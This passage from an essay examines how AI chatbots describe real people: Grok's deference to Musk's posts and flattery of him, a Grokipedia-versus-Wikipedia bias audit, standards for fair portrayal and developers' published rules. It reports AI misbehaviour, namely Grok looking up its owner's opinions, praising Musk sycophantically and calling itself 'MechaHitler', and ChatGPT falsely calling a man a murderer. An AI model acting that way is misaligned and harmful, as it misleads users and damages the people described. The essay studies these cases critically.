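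In *Grok*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a case from the same month. He asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and had then looked up what xAI or Musk thought. On this account, Grok deferred to Musk because it associated itself with its owner, not because anyone had told it to. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

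The statement also covered a second fault, in which Grok searched the web when users asked for its surname and found a viral meme about an incident where it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Bernklau believes that published stories harmed him in a similar way, but he had to rely on Microsoft for protection, whereas xAI could protect its own product with a few lines in a prompt.

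In November 2025 Grok began to flatter Musk. Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI tells users he is fitter than LeBron James* reports that he often came out on top whatever the comparison, including intelligence, athleticism and divinity. Many of the posts were later deleted. MobileSyrup (2025) quotes Musk as saying Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke a bad answer, but Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* says many of the questions seemed straightforward.

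Asking Grok the same questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's could have settled much of this. If Grok also ranked that billionaire above LeBron James, the questions were probably the cause. If it did so only for Musk, the cause was the model, its instructions or the pages it retrieved.

### The editors of Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Musk has also attacked Wikipedia, calling it "Wokepedia" and an extension of "legacy media propaganda". In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that Grok writes, and presented it as a more neutral alternative. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested that claim in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, using the two encyclopaedias' English articles about 1,394 members of government from 145 countries.

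The study started with 9,752 people who had served in a government between 2016 and 2023. It gave each politician their party's scores on nine political scales, including economic policy, LGBT equality and commitment to democratic pluralism. The scores came from V-Party, a database in which experts rate political parties, so language models did not define the categories used to judge the models themselves. The study excluded most of the politicians because they did not have an article in both encyclopaedias.

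Four models then rated the stance of every article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The prompt defined neutrality along the lines of Wikipedia's policy. Among other things, a neutral text presents significant viewpoints in proportion, separates facts from opinions and avoids judgemental language.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral (%) | Wikipedia articles rated neutral (%) | Average strength of bias, Grokipedia | Average strength of bias, Wikipedia |
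|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 0.946 | 0.707 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6 | 70.0 | 0.424 | 0.383 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2 | 86.7 | 0.284 | 0.192 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2 | 89.7 | 0.203 | 0.127 |

The strength of bias ignores direction, so a score of 0 would mean that a judge rated every article neutral. All four judges rated Grokipedia as more biased, even Grok, whose scores showed the smallest gap between the two encyclopaedias. Their scores varied widely, and all four gave an article the same rating only 24% of the time. An auditor who used DeepSeek alone would have concluded that both encyclopaedias were nearly neutral.

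To find out whom the articles favoured, the researchers estimated, for each encyclopaedia,

rating = a + b₁x₁ + … + b₉x₉ + the judge's usual leniency

where each x is a politician's position on one scale, in standard deviations, and each b is the change in rating that goes with it. On economic policy, b was 0.221 for Grokipedia and −0.005 for Wikipedia. So if one minister's party stands two standard deviations to the right of another's and the two are otherwise alike, Grokipedia's article will be about 0.44 points more favourable, a little under half a step on the scale. Wikipedia's two articles will be about equally favourable. For support of LGBT equality, b was −0.095 in Grokipedia and 0.077 in Wikipedia. Grokipedia also favoured politicians from parties committed to pluralism, at 0.119.

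According to the paper, ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 5.9% in Wikipedia's. But those figures also include differences in leniency between judges, so ideology alone must explain less in both cases.

In an audit of a single source, a favourable article may simply reflect an admirable career. Here both encyclopaedias describe the same career, so a difference between them must come from how they present it. The comparison does not show which of the two is closer to the truth.

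Several things could have inflated the gap. Earlier studies found Grokipedia's articles much longer than Wikipedia's, and a longer text gives a judge more chances to notice a loaded phrase, but the analysis doesn't adjust for length. The researchers also didn't check the ratings against human readers. They worried that a definition modelled on Wikipedia's policy would favour Wikipedia, so they removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. The judges gave the same label 86% of the time. But they could still favour Wikipedia, because language models are trained on so much of it that they may have learned from it what a neutral biography sounds like.

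Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who argue in public, but Vlahos and colleagues cite research finding that most are Western, young, white and male. They also cite an earlier analysis that found a mild to moderate tendency in Wikipedia to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment. Grokipedia's editor is a model, Grok, and the researchers can't say whether the site's slant comes from Grok's training or from xAI's instructions for writing the articles. The choice of editor affects more than the two sites' readers, because chatbots have begun to cite Grokipedia and developers may train future models on it.

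### Five standards and three people

The parties in these episodes relied on different standards, often without stating them. Five standards recur, and they give different results for different kinds of people.

Colin Dapprey, an invented plumber, stole from a customer in 2004, spent three months in prison and has not offended since. In Britain his conviction is now "spent", so he can leave it out of most job applications. Richard Nixon resigned as US president in 1974 over the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. Ines Corvale, also invented, screamed at a cashier in 2019 while another customer filmed her, and dozens of news sites ran the clip.

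| Standard | Dapprey, the plumber | Nixon, the president | Corvale, the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | A model may mention the theft for ever | Watergate stays | The clip stays |
| What reliable sources report | Court reports support the theft | Watergate stays, alongside the rest of his presidency | Many sources report the clip, and little else about her |
| Fairness over time | The theft fades | Watergate fades too, without an exception for public office | The clip fades |
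| Equal treatment | The same as for any other petty thief | The same as for any president who did likewise | The same as for people whom nobody filmed |
| Control by the subject | He removes the theft | He could have removed Watergate | She removes the clip |

**Accuracy** takes the least judgment to enforce, because a judge can check whether a court convicted someone without deciding whether the conviction matters. That standard is enough for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer. But it doesn't prevent selective descriptions, since a model can mention only Dapprey's theft without writing anything false. The law doesn't always treat accuracy as enough either. Truth is normally a complete defence to a libel claim, but in Britain a publisher who reports a spent conviction out of malice loses that defence.

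Relying on reliable sources leaves the judgement to people who check facts professionally, and lets others check the basis for it. Wikipedia has the most developed version of this approach. Its policy on living people tells editors to immediately remove contentious claims that lack good sources, but to keep well-documented allegations about public figures even if the subject dislikes them. For people who are not public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out an accusation of a crime unless a court has convicted the person. The policy also discourages articles about people known for a single event, so Corvale probably wouldn't have one.

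That last rule is important, but it is harder for a chatbot to follow, because a chatbot has to answer whenever someone types Dapprey's name, whereas an encyclopaedia can have no page on him. Pretraining also doesn't rank sources as editors do. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, attributing a claim to a respected institution made no difference to how well models absorbed it. Musk objects that the choice of reliable sources is itself partisan. Even if he is right, his objection doesn't supply a better method, since the audit suggests that an encyclopaedia without Wikipedia's editors can still slant its articles.

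The case for **fairness over time** is that people change. A theft in 2004 is weak evidence about a plumber in 2026, and if the record never fades, his punishment effectively continues after his sentence has ended. A developer could account for this by giving old stories less weight in training. If a story's weight halved every ten years, Marbrook's 80 sentences about the accusation would count as 20 after 20 years. With 20 new sentences about buses, the accusation's share would fall from 80% to 50%. If the weight halved every 20 years, the share would be 67%, so the portrayal depends on the period the developer chooses.

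Such a rule would mostly preserve associations with Watergate, because historians and reporters write about it every year. But it would also preserve Corvale's clip if websites kept including it in lists of rude customers. Counting only the years also ignores how a person has behaved since. In 2018 an English judge ruled on requests by two businessmen for Google to delist reports of their spent convictions. He ruled for the one who had shown remorse and against the one who had continued to mislead the public.

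**Equal treatment** is a practical standard because people can test for it without agreeing on how harsh a description should be. It is also the standard behind the fairest part of the complaint about Gemini. But it is hard to decide who is comparable. A rule that Republicans and Democrats must score the same on average would require a model to describe Nixon more favorably or someone else more harshly, regardless of what either did. A rule that politicians with the same record must score the same is much better, but someone has to write down the records. The standard helps Corvale even less, because the people most comparable to her are the thousands who have shouted at cashiers without being filmed, and models have no information about them.

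The case for giving people **control** over what models associate with them is that they often know the facts best and bear the harm. Holmen, for example, knew better than anyone that he had killed no one. The public loses little when private people have this control, and OpenAI already lets adult public figures opt out of having its models draw them. But powerful people could use it to remove records that matter to the public. In September 1974, Nixon reached an agreement with the government that would have let him have his White House tapes destroyed after five years, and Congress had to pass a law to stop it. Control can also extend beyond a person's own record, as when Robby Starbuck's settlement with Meta made him an adviser on political bias in its AI generally.

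A weaker form, a right to reply, avoids most of this because the subject can add a statement but can't delete anything. Nixon could have given his version of Watergate, but the tapes would have remained available. A right to reply suits chatbots that search the web, since they could find the reply whenever someone asks about the subject. It would have much less effect on a model's weights, because the reply would be one statement among everything else in the training text.

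The five standards agree about plain falsehoods but disagree about matters that are true and well reported. In those cases, the most useful single fact is whether the person held power over others. European law on delisting already gives heavy weight to a person's role in public life. That role isn't always clear, though, and a model that only counts mentions can misclassify someone like Corvale as a public figure because of a viral clip.

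### What developers' rules cover

The companies have published some rules of their own. The goals of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) include preventing serious harm to "users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The "others" include any person a user asks about, who has no contract with the company and may never see the answer. The document tells models to withhold private or sensitive information about people even when it is online, but to share ordinary public information about public figures. It also tells them to take an objective point of view on contested questions and describe the significant positions fairly.

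Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be even-handed on political subjects and to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. It also says Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help people make defamatory claims about real people. These rules apply to Anthropic's general-access models and don't fully fit some of its specialised ones. xAI's published instructions are much shorter and can change overnight, as the episodes of 2025 showed.

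These rules would forbid the false murder story about Holmen, and OpenAI's privacy rule would forbid supplying Bernklau's address, as Copilot did. But a model that opened every description of Marbrook with the accusation, correctly labelled as an accusation, would break none of the specific prohibitions. It might fail the test of fairness, but no one could tell from a single answer. The company also judges its own compliance, and people like Dapprey have no part in writing the rules.

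### Whether a description can be neutral

Some researchers doubt that any of these rules can produce a neutral portrayal. Buyl and colleagues, who had 19 models describe nearly 4,000 political figures, cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci for the view that ideological neutrality is an ill-posed and possibly harmful idea. Anyone who describes Nixon in one sentence has to decide whether to mention Watergate, his opening to China, or both, and in what order. Each choice depends on a view of what matters in a president, and a company or government that calls its version "unbiased" hides that view from criticism.

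They prefer Chantal Mouffe's idea of agonistic pluralism, in which opposing views compete openly. For chatbots, this would mean models with different outlooks that users can compare. On this view, differences between developers are healthy, and a government that orders every model to be neutral is imposing its own ideology.

One reply is that bias comes in degrees, even if nobody can eliminate it. Two of the researchers who made the argument, Bied and De Bie, later carried out the Grokipedia audit with Vlahos. They state that their measure of neutrality is not absolute, but they use it to rank two encyclopaedias, and all four judges agreed on the order. A defender of the original argument could answer that the ranking depends on a definition of neutrality taken from one of those encyclopaedias.

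Another reply is that even if no sentence about Nixon is neutral, the procedure can be. A developer can apply the same rule to every name and publish it. This would have met the complaint about Gemini. By that standard, xAI's February instruction was easy to condemn because it named two people. But choosing a rule also involves judgement. Even a rule that sounds impartial, such as "always mention criminal convictions", would have worked against Alexei Navalny in Russia, because the European Court of Human Rights found his convictions arbitrary.

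Pluralism works only when there are several accounts of the same person. Thousands of writers disagree about Modi, so models with different outlooks could draw on different sources, and readers could compare the results. If the only published text about Colin Dapprey is three court reports from 2004 about a theft, every model will have learned from the same three, and competition between models won't help him. In cases like his, someone still has to decide whether a chatbot should mention the theft.
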